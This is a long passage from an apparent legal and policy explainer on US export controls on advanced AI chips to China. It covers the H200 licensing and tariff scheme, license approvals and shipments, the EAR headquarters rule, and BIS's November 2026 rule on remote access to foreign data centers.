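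Many of the Chinese buyers are cloud companies, so the rule also covers customers who rent the chips. The applicant must list the intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and those elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. It must verify that the cloud provider will not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's authorization. The provider may not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. A company with a public chatbot would find it difficult to comply with this, because it can't know whom every user works for.

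### How the government collects 25 percent

The government's 25 percent share of these sales is legally an import duty, though news reports often describe it as a cut of the revenue. President Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so taxing the chips when they enter the United States avoids an obvious legal challenge, at least in form.

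The duty applies because the BIS rule requires the chips to pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the importer brings them into the United States for testing and pays customs 25 percent of their declared value. The exporter then ships them to China under its license. The duty on a chip with a customs value of $20,000 is $5,000, even if the Chinese buyer pays $30,000.

The presidential proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines the covered chips by two narrow bands:

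- The H200 fits the band for chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s.
- The MI325X fits the band for chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H100 falls in neither band because its memory is too slow, so an exporter with a license could apparently send H100s to China through the United States without paying the duty.

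The duty exempts most uses in the United States, including large data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) therefore describes it as a duty on chips not intended for use in the United States.

Companies that import goods and then export them can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. It also locks in the 25 percent rate for any covered chip that enters the US market from a foreign trade zone, a site where companies can hold goods before formally importing them. A company probably can't avoid the duty by testing chips in a zone and sending them straight on to China, because BIS requires testing within the US customs territory and customs law generally treats these zones as outside it.

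### Licenses granted and chips delivered

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on the license applications. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Of those, 150,000 were for Tencent, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports similar quantities for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and almost 100,000 chips for companies in the Didi ride-hailing group.

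BIS approved a much larger share of some buyers' requests than of others'. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Tencent, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for, though BYD asked for only 4,000 chips. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) adds that BIS refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That fits the rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

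Deliveries were far lower than these approval figures. Mathur notes that several of the largest approved orders were marked "not shipped" in the data. By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

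Sales then picked up for one quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, including the H200, and that Nvidia did not give a separate H200 figure. China contributed about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter.

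On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### China's own restrictions

Even if the US licenses a sale, the Chinese buyer needs its own government's permission to import the chips. In December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would need. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the officials considered allowing only companies that also invested in Chinese AI chips to import them.

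Chinese officials later let in a limited number of H200s. Citing a July report by The Information, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* says that officials told companies they could buy some for training models, and that total approvals might be below 200,000. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and small quantities had entered China by indirect routes.

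CNA also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of sales had included all 600,000 chips, their average price would have been at most $4,000, which is implausibly low. At an illustrative price of $25,000, the sales would cover 96,000 chips. Eastland and Ford report that China accounted for less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the previous quarter, so earlier sales do not explain the gap. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed.

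Chinese companies have meanwhile looked for other hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than H200-class chips and comply with the export rules. The combined list price is above $35 billion. If Nvidia fills those orders, the companies will receive several times as many cards as the number of H200-class chips that BIS approved.

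In November 2026, the Commerce Department still cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 licensing. Exporting under the rule was therefore still legally possible, but Nvidia had stopped doing so, and the Chinese government was letting in few chips.

### The dispute over the sales

Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia and AMD have similarly argued that sales to China help US national security. They reason that Chinese developers who use American chips will keep writing software for them and depend on American suppliers, while Chinese chipmakers lose customers and revenue. Huang had warned that keeping American companies out would benefit their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware gives this some support, reporting that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022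 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress.

The administration also argues that the chips on offer are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). By November, Nvidia's best products were two generations ahead of the H200. The volume cap adds to this argument, since American customers can buy at least twice as many H200s as Chinese customers can, as well as the newer chips.

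Critics compare the H200 with chips China can make itself. CNA reports that Chinese alternatives do not yet match it, particularly for training models with Nvidia's software. By the end of October, one seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they had a good substitute. The quantities are also large, with Tencent alone receiving approval for about 73 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

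According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January House hearing did not expect China to overtake the United States in AI soon, but they warned that access to advanced American chips could greatly help China's AI and military programs. In April, after a classified briefing whose evidence outsiders can't assess, Mast and the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that chip controls had strengthened the US lead in AI.

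Two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, made a legal argument in a letter to Kessler, which the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks (2025) released on December 22. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports that they cited the Export Control Reform Act's policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They noted that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications". The quotation is awkward for the administration because it comes from its own Justice Department, but it describes what the chips can do and is not evidence about any particular buyer.

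Whether sales would make China dependent on American chips is harder to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some expect sales to make Chinese companies more reliant on American suppliers, while others think the chips would fill a gap in China's own capabilities. It adds that China was already pursuing technological self-reliance. The Chinese government's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests that it too sees dependence as a risk. But if it admits American chips mainly for training and reserves inference for Chinese ones, it gets help where its industry is weakest and protects a market for its own chipmakers. This favors the critics, because the administration's argument requires sales broad enough to displace Chinese chips, and the Chinese government can prevent that.

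According to the committee's data, BIS also approved 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of helping China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether there had been a serious national security review. The dates weaken his criticism somewhat. Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent, whose share was 17 percent, had been on the list since January 2025.

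The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not bar a company from receiving a license, so BIS could approve Tencent without breaking its own rule. But the rule excludes military end users, and the Pentagon's accusation seems a good reason to examine closely whether Tencent is one. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressured his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and the licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes. A slow process could still have involved pressure on staff, and the published totals do not show how thoroughly BIS checked each buyer.

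Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress before such exports and would let Congress block them. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, 2026), despite opposition from within the White House. It had not become law by late November.

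## The headquarters rule for Chinese firms outside China

A Chinese company that cannot get a license for chips in Shanghai might order them for a subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt instead. Since November 17, 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR has required a license for such orders. The rule covers advanced AI chips, and boards and servers that contain them, sent to any foreign country for a firm headquartered in a restricted country or for its subsidiary, whether or not the firm is on a US restricted-party list.

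BIS created the control in the same October 2023 rule that dropped the interconnect condition for chips. The control covers 3A090.a, 3A090.b, 4A090 and the related ".z" paragraphs. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23) requires a license only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden recipient or use at the time of the export, reexport or transfer. BIS confirmed in its 2023 FAQs that its worldwide controls do not cover shipments into the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Virginia can therefore buy the same servers for use there without an export license.

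### A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company

Suppose a Beijing software company owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary has 60 employees, runs its own computers and appears on no US list. In spring 2024, it orders ten servers, each with eight H100 chips, from a dealer in California.

The servers are classified under 4A090, but at that time a dealer could ship them to most buyers in Singapore without a license. This sale needed one because the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in Beijing. A dealer who checked only the item, the destination and the buyer's name would have missed this. A distributor that already had the servers in Singapore would also have needed a license to deliver them to this buyer, because the rule covers transfers within a country.

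If the subsidiary placed the order today, the dealer would need a license even without the headquarters rule, because the November 2026 rule requires one for most buyers in Singapore. The location of the parent's headquarters would still affect the dealer's chances of getting the license. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS reviews applications for Singapore case by case, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for restricted-country firms outside China when it eased the policy on H200-class chips in January. Ordering through a German subsidiary wouldn't help the Beijing company, because the headquarters rule applies there too.

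### Finding the headquarters and the ultimate parent

A seller needs to know where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. This is not difficult for a simple corporate group. The seller asks for a chart of the buyer's owners, compares it with company registers and annual reports, and follows the shareholdings upward until it reaches a company that has no parent. It then checks where that company's senior managers work.

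Crowell & Moring, a law firm, advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns or controls their customers, wherever the customers operate. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, writing on Mondaq, recommend identifying the customer's parent company before shipping and rechecking recent deals.

The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, not where it is registered. For example, Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company but runs its business from Hangzhou, so a seller should treat Alibaba's foreign subsidiaries as restricted-country firms.

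The rule is harder to apply to joint ventures. If a Beijing company and a Munich company each own half of a data center in Thailand, the data center may have two ultimate parents or none. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that exporters have asked since 2023 whether a firm can have more than one. BIS did not answer that question in its May 2026 guidance, and it prolonged the debate by referring at one point to entities that have "ultimate parent companies" in the restricted countries. A cautious seller would assume that one Chinese parent is enough for the rule to apply.

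An investment fund can be owned mostly from one country and controlled from another. Suppose a manager in Singapore runs a fund that owns a data center company, and Chinese investors supplied 70 percent of the money. Investors in a fund usually can't direct what it does, so the company may be controlled from Singapore despite its mostly Chinese ownership. The rule is also hard to apply to a company whose only shareholder is a Chinese citizen, because the rule refers to a parent company and an individual is not one.

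The November 2026 rule may have widened the headquarters test. In it, BIS tells exporters to find out whether a data center's customers are under direct or indirect "ownership or control" from a restricted country. Holland & Knight reads this as an expansive view of "ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership. But the instruction is part of the new control on data centers, and BIS has not clearly extended it to the older headquarters rule. The headquarters rule also sets no ownership percentage. BIS has a 50 percent ownership test for affiliates of listed companies, but has suspended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

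Under the rule's wording, a startup with no Chinese parent stops being a restricted-country firm if it moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. But a new address is weak evidence that the headquarters has moved if the chief executive and most of the managers are still in Beijing. BIS is likely to look closely at recent moves. Lawyers at Sheppard note in National Law Review (2026) that the preamble to the November rule justifies the ownership checks as a way to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

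### The doubt about whether the rule was in force

For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license for these chips worldwide. It made the headquarters requirement for 3A090.a chips, and for equipment containing them, part of this worldwide requirement and moved it from section 744.23 to section 742.6. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters then asked whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the headquarters requirement.

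Baker McKenzie notes that the less powerful 3A090.b chips had stayed in section 744.23. As written, the headquarters rule therefore clearly applied to them, but whether it applied to the more powerful H100 was in doubt.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, said that the headquarters requirement was still in force. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the agency had declined to enforce only the new requirements in that rule. An exporter could rely on the non-enforcement policy for a shipment to Singapore, for example, only if the chips were not for a restricted-country firm. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered servers and ".z" items containing 3A090.a chips.

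BIS has the stronger argument. Exporters had been subject to the headquarters requirement for 14 months before the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, so it was hardly a new burden under that rule.

The guidance placed the requirement in section 742.6, where controls generally have no knowledge test. Baker McKenzie instead describes the effect of non-enforcement as a return to the end-use control in section 744.23, which does have one. If a customer successfully hid its Chinese parent from a seller in early 2026, the seller may have violated section 742.6 as BIS reads it, but not section 744.23. The difference matters mainly for past sales, because BIS again relies on section 744.23 in the November 2026 rule.

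The guidance also allows "bona fide operators" of data centers that otherwise comply with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already have "until further notice". Without that assurance, General Prohibition 10 could have made it illegal even to repair a server that someone had exported without a license. BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and the relief does not cover new purchases.

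Shortly before BIS issued the guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress and the Comptroller General required for the non-enforcement policy to take effect. Baker McKenzie did not think the finding changed anything for companies exporting under the rules that preceded the AI Diffusion Rule.

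### What "for an entity" means

The headquarters rule covers chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. According to the preamble to the November 2026 rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, the control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the entity receives or operates the chips, though a company could read "for an entity" as having that limit.

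BIS says the control also applies if a restricted-country firm buys the chips, directly or indirectly, even if another company receives them. It applies as well if the firm is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center's computing capacity, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the total.

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H200s for a data center and has already agreed to rent 600 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Under BIS's reading, the chips are for the Hangzhou company, even though the Malaysian company owns them and none of them goes to China. A seller that knows about the agreement needs a license under the headquarters rule. An agreement for 400 chips would not meet the 50 percent test.

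The 50 percent test has no minimum size, while the new data center control starts at 12 million aggregate TPP. The 600 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 million, so the rental falls under the headquarters rule but not the new control. If the Hangzhou company rented 3,000 chips in a data center of 10,000, the new control would apply, but the 50 percent test would not be met.

The result can depend on whether a seller measures the customer's share of the whole data center or of the individual item. The passage that Holland & Knight quotes refers to the capacity of the data center, while Steptoe describes the test as covering the exclusive or primary user of "the item". Steptoe asks what this means for bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines that a provider rents to one customer. A Chinese company that rents 10 such servers in a building with 1,000 uses 1 percent of the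 data center but is the only user of those 10 machines. The servers need a license under this test if the seller measures use of each machine, but not if it measures use of the data center.

BIS also refers to a single entity as the primary user, so it is unclear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 30 percent each would together meet the test. A customer's share can also change from month to month. If a data center opens without Chinese customers and signs one a year later, the original seller probably had no knowledge of a forbidden use when it shipped the chips. The operator faces more risk because BIS could treat the change of use as a transfer, as WilmerHale notes BIS does under the new data center control.

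### BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing

Cloud companies had long relied on advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that seemed to allow them to rent computing power to Chinese customers. In January 2009, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computational capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. It added that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

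BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. BIS said that software is not exported when a foreign customer uses it on a server in the United States without downloading it.

The 2009 opinion had limits. A provider that sends controlled software or technical manuals to a customer is exporting them. US persons also need a license to knowingly give direct help to certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even through a service that is otherwise outside the EAR. BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

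A part of the opinion more relevant to the present dispute concerns a license exception for computers. The exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using machines shipped under it, in person or remotely. BIS said that this bar could still apply after a cloud provider received such a machine, even though the cloud service was not subject to the EAR. It exempted systems that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. So even in 2009, BIS distinguished between regulating a cloud service and putting conditions on the hardware behind it.

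### Whether the rule always covered remote users

That distinction is the best support for BIS's position. The headquarters rule regulates shipments of chips, and a shipment can be "for" a company that never takes possession of them. If a Beijing company pays a Singapore broker to buy servers and install them in Jakarta, most people would say the servers were for the Beijing company. BIS had also used similar language before the dispute. Its 2024 rule on trusted data centers, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, described the 2023 controls as covering certain end uses "conducted on behalf of" restricted-country firms, although that passage did not mention rented computing power.

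The Sheppard lawyers object that BIS is applying a ban on renting retroactively. They note that the 2023 rule did not expressly include computing power delivered as a service, and that Chinese companies appeared free to rent abroad what they could not buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) likewise concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that export controls did not bar such remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center deployments "significant but contestable".

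BIS's conduct supports the objectors. When it issued the headquarters rule in 2023, it asked the public what further regulation it would need to stop China from using rented computing power to undermine the chip controls. In May 2025, it warned foreign companies that they could be added to the Entity List for training models for restricted-country parties if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that this warning applied "even where no export violation occurs". BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters rule did not mention remote users, and it opened by describing exports "to" restricted-country firms.

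BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in BIS's authority helped the bill pass the House. The bill has not become law. BIS could fairly say it wanted the bill, and later the data center control, for the many rentals in which a Chinese customer takes less than half of the capacity, and it does describe the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". But that would not explain why BIS waited three years to tell companies about the majority rentals it now says were covered all along.

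The claim that the rule "always" meant this therefore holds up well where a restricted-country firm bought the chips through someone else. It is plausible where a seller knew that a data center existed to serve a single Chinese customer. It is weakest where a Chinese customer took, say, 55 percent of a data center's capacity, because nothing in the 2023 wording would have led an exporter to infer a 50 percent threshold. US courts are generally reluctant to let an agency punish a company without fair warning of how the agency reads a rule, and BIS's 2009 advice would help a company argue that it had no such warning.

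The objection has limits too. The 2009 opinion was a response to a service provider's questions and did not permit chip sellers to ignore who would use their hardware. Misunderstanding the law also does not excuse a seller under the knowledge test, which concerns facts such as whether the seller knew that a Chinese company would use most of the capacity.

BIS says that companies in violation of the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", a report of one's own violation that can reduce the penalty. A company that sold chips in 2024 to a data center with a majority Chinese customer may, by disclosing the sale, concede BIS's reading of the rule when it could have contested it, but if it stays silent and that reading prevails, it loses the credit for coming forward. A company that bought on behalf of a Chinese parent has much less reason to wait, since its legal defense is weaker.

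## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

A company in Shanghai that can't get a license to buy H100s may still be able to rent time on them in a data center abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this demand with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as importers of advanced AI chips, often among the ten largest. Under BIS's reading of the headquarters rule, a seller already needs a license if a restricted-country firm will use more than half of a data center's capacity. Section 744.24, which BIS added to the EAR in November 2026, covers large rentals even when they take up a small share of the data center.

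The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but according to its November 15 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually describe their own rules this way, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

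The rule took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register. It is an interim final rule, so BIS applies it immediately and may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Some shipments already on their way on November 19 can go ahead under the earlier rules if they arrive within 30 days.

In the rule, BIS writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip such as the H100, and the term does not limit the rule to systems that outperform people.

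### When a sale needs a license

A seller needs a license under section 744.24 if it has knowledge that covered items are going to a data center outside the United States that gives, or will give, restricted-country firms access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The covered items are the processors in 3A090, the equipment in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered.

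The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad, so an American cloud company's site in Ireland faces the same limit as an Irish competitor's.

The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States because, as National Law Review explains, installing chips there is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. Section 744.24 would require a license if a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt, but not if it rented 10,000 in Virginia. That is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers, but it follows from BIS's choice to regulate the movement and use of exported chips.

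No license exception is available unless BIS provides one, so a seller cannot use NAC for the less powerful chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial for direct sales to restricted-country firms. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to impose the license requirement on a company that has no knowledge of a forbidden use.

### What 12 million TPP means in hardware

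The more powerful the chip, the fewer it takes to reach the limit. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is about 757.96, so a data center can give restricted-country firms access to at most 757 of these chips without passing the limit. The table shows the same calculation for other hardware, using the approximate TPP figures in National Law Review. An NVL72 is an Nvidia rack of 72 chips wired together.

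| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 (11,984,824) | 758 (12,000,656) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 (11,986,587) | 574 (12,007,506) |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 (11,988,000) | 334 (12,024,000) |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 (11,988,000) | 223 (12,042,000) |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 4 (10,368,000) | 5 (12,960,000) |
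| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 3 (11,664,000) | 4 (15,552,000) |

This is a small installation by industry standards. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to hold 758 chips would draw just under one megawatt, not counting cooling. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to each end user in most countries without a license. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters about that allowance, described such quantities as well below what the most advanced AI models need for training. The new limit is 45 percent of that figure, yet BIS now justifies it as enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

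The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The old allowance governed a year's purchases by buyers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, while the new limit governs what restricted-country firms can use at one time. A developer with less hardware than the leading companies have could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 below the limit, but it would take longer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million. With 757 of those chips, which would fall below the limit, the same training would take about 2.7 times as long if speed fell in proportion to the number of chips.

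BIS's threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented, because TPP is a rate. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but renting 700 for three years does not, even though it provides nearly 400 times as many chip-hours.

### Linked data centers and multiple customers

BIS adds up the access that restricted-country firms have across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the limit just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Linked data centers are sites networked, physically or digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

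Suppose an operator rents a Beijing company 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Paris. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the operator's software treats the two sites as one pool and moves jobs between them, the limit applies to their combined total of about 12.7 million. If the sites run independently, each probably stays below the limit. An ordinary cloud company falls between these cases, since its sites all have network connections and often keep backup copies of each other's data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, and identifies the counting method as a main issue for public comments.

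The rule's linking test restricts large training projects more effectively than it restricts widespread inference, although BIS wants to limit both. The chips that train a large model usually have to be in one place or in closely connected sites. For inference, a company can answer users' questions by running separate copies of a finished model in many places, and those copies don't need to communicate with each other.

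It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all restricted-country customers together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data center, each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests adding the customers' totals together. Katten advises operators to track capacity "per customer group", which suggests separate totals for unrelated customers. BIS refers to "an entity" in one sentence of the preamble and to "companies" in the next. Adding all the customers together is safer until BIS clarifies this.

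### Customers that train or supply models for others

The limit can apply even if no restricted-country firm logs in to the data center. In a preamble passage quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS extends the control to a data center whose customer trains models for a restricted-country firm, participates in that training or provides models to one. Suppose a company in Dublin rents 2,000 H200s and uses them to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen. A chip seller that knew about the Dublin company's contract would need a license to supply the data center.

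The wording about providing models is the broadest. It could cover sending a model's weights to a customer, selling access over the internet, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. If it covers all three, many AI companies outside China "provide" models to Chinese firms. BIS's wording also doesn't specify how much capacity to count. If the Dublin company uses all 2,000 chips to train one general-purpose model and a Shenzhen firm later buys a small subscription, counting all the chips seems excessive, but there is no obvious way to calculate a smaller share.

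This part of the control is also hard to reconcile with the same rule's repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for model weights. The Dublin company could apparently send its finished model to Shenzhen without a license under that requirement, but the supplier of its data center might need a license for the chips that trained it.

### What a seller must do before shipping

Suppose a dealer in Taiwan has an order for 1,000 H200s from a data center company in Norway. The dealer must first find out who will use them. Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), sellers must obtain information about the data center's own "know your customer" checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

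The dealer can ask about a data center's checks without demanding its customer list, which is commercially sensitive. The Norwegian company might satisfy the dealer by describing how it screens customers and sharing the results for large accounts, along with figures for the capacity that restricted-country firms use. A description of the procedure alone would do little to help the dealer judge whether the data center exceeds the limit.

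The ownership question covers more companies than the license requirement does. For example, the data center's checks should reveal that a Toronto company's only owner lives in Shanghai. But an individual is not a parent company, so the Toronto company's rentals don't clearly count toward the 12 million. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) merges the two tests and treats any company that people in China own or control as a covered customer. BIS's summary of the license requirement refers only to where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

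If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before proceeding. BIS would normally have to prove that the seller knew, but here the seller has to overcome a presumption that it did. An honest data center can create this problem for its suppliers if it rents blocks of servers to resellers and does not know who their customers are.

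Other evidence may resolve the red flag. If the Norwegian data center would have only 500 H100s and no links to other sites, its total capacity would be about 7.9 million TPP, so it could not exceed the limit no matter who its customers were. It would also be fairly easy to resolve the red flag for a data center that a national weather service uses for its own forecasts.

If the dealer concludes that it doesn't need a license, it must send the recipient a notice about future use, which Katten says must be in writing. According to a summary in National Law Review (2026), the notice must explain that switching to the restricted use later will require BIS authorization, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. Jones Day adds that the notice must say that the company that uses or transfers the items for that purpose has to get the license. A data center that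 has received this notice will find it hard to argue later that it didn't know about the rule.

The dealer also has to keep records of the information it relied on. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. These records matter more than usual because a data center's customers change, and BIS may ask in 2030 what the dealer knew in 2026.

### If the customers change after delivery

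Suppose the Norwegian data center opens with only European customers and a year later agrees to rent 800 of its H200s to a company in Hangzhou. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer (in-country), so whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a license first. This applies even to a company that bought the data center secondhand and had no part in the original import.

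A data center can also exceed the limit without signing a new contract. Many cloud customers use software that automatically rents more servers when demand rises. If the Hangzhou company starts with 700 H200s and its software adds 60 more overnight, the data center has exceeded the limit. An operator that serves restricted-country firms therefore needs to cap their capacity in its systems as well as in its contracts.

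Katten recommends that operators ask customers whether they will train models and for whom, and that they prohibit resale to restricted-country firms. It also recommends contracts that let the operator audit a customer, suspend its service or end the agreement. Because a cutoff of chips could leave a borrower unable to repay, Katten advises banks that finance data centers to add export controls to their loan checks and default terms.

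The original seller's position is less certain. Liability under Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knew at the time of the sale, so the Taiwanese dealer did not violate it by failing to predict the Hangzhou contract. But if the dealer learns of the contract, it needs a license to ship more servers. Under General Prohibition 10, it could also be liable for servicing the original chips if it knew that the operator had changed their use without a license. National Law Review therefore suggests that suppliers consider whether their procedures can detect changes after delivery.

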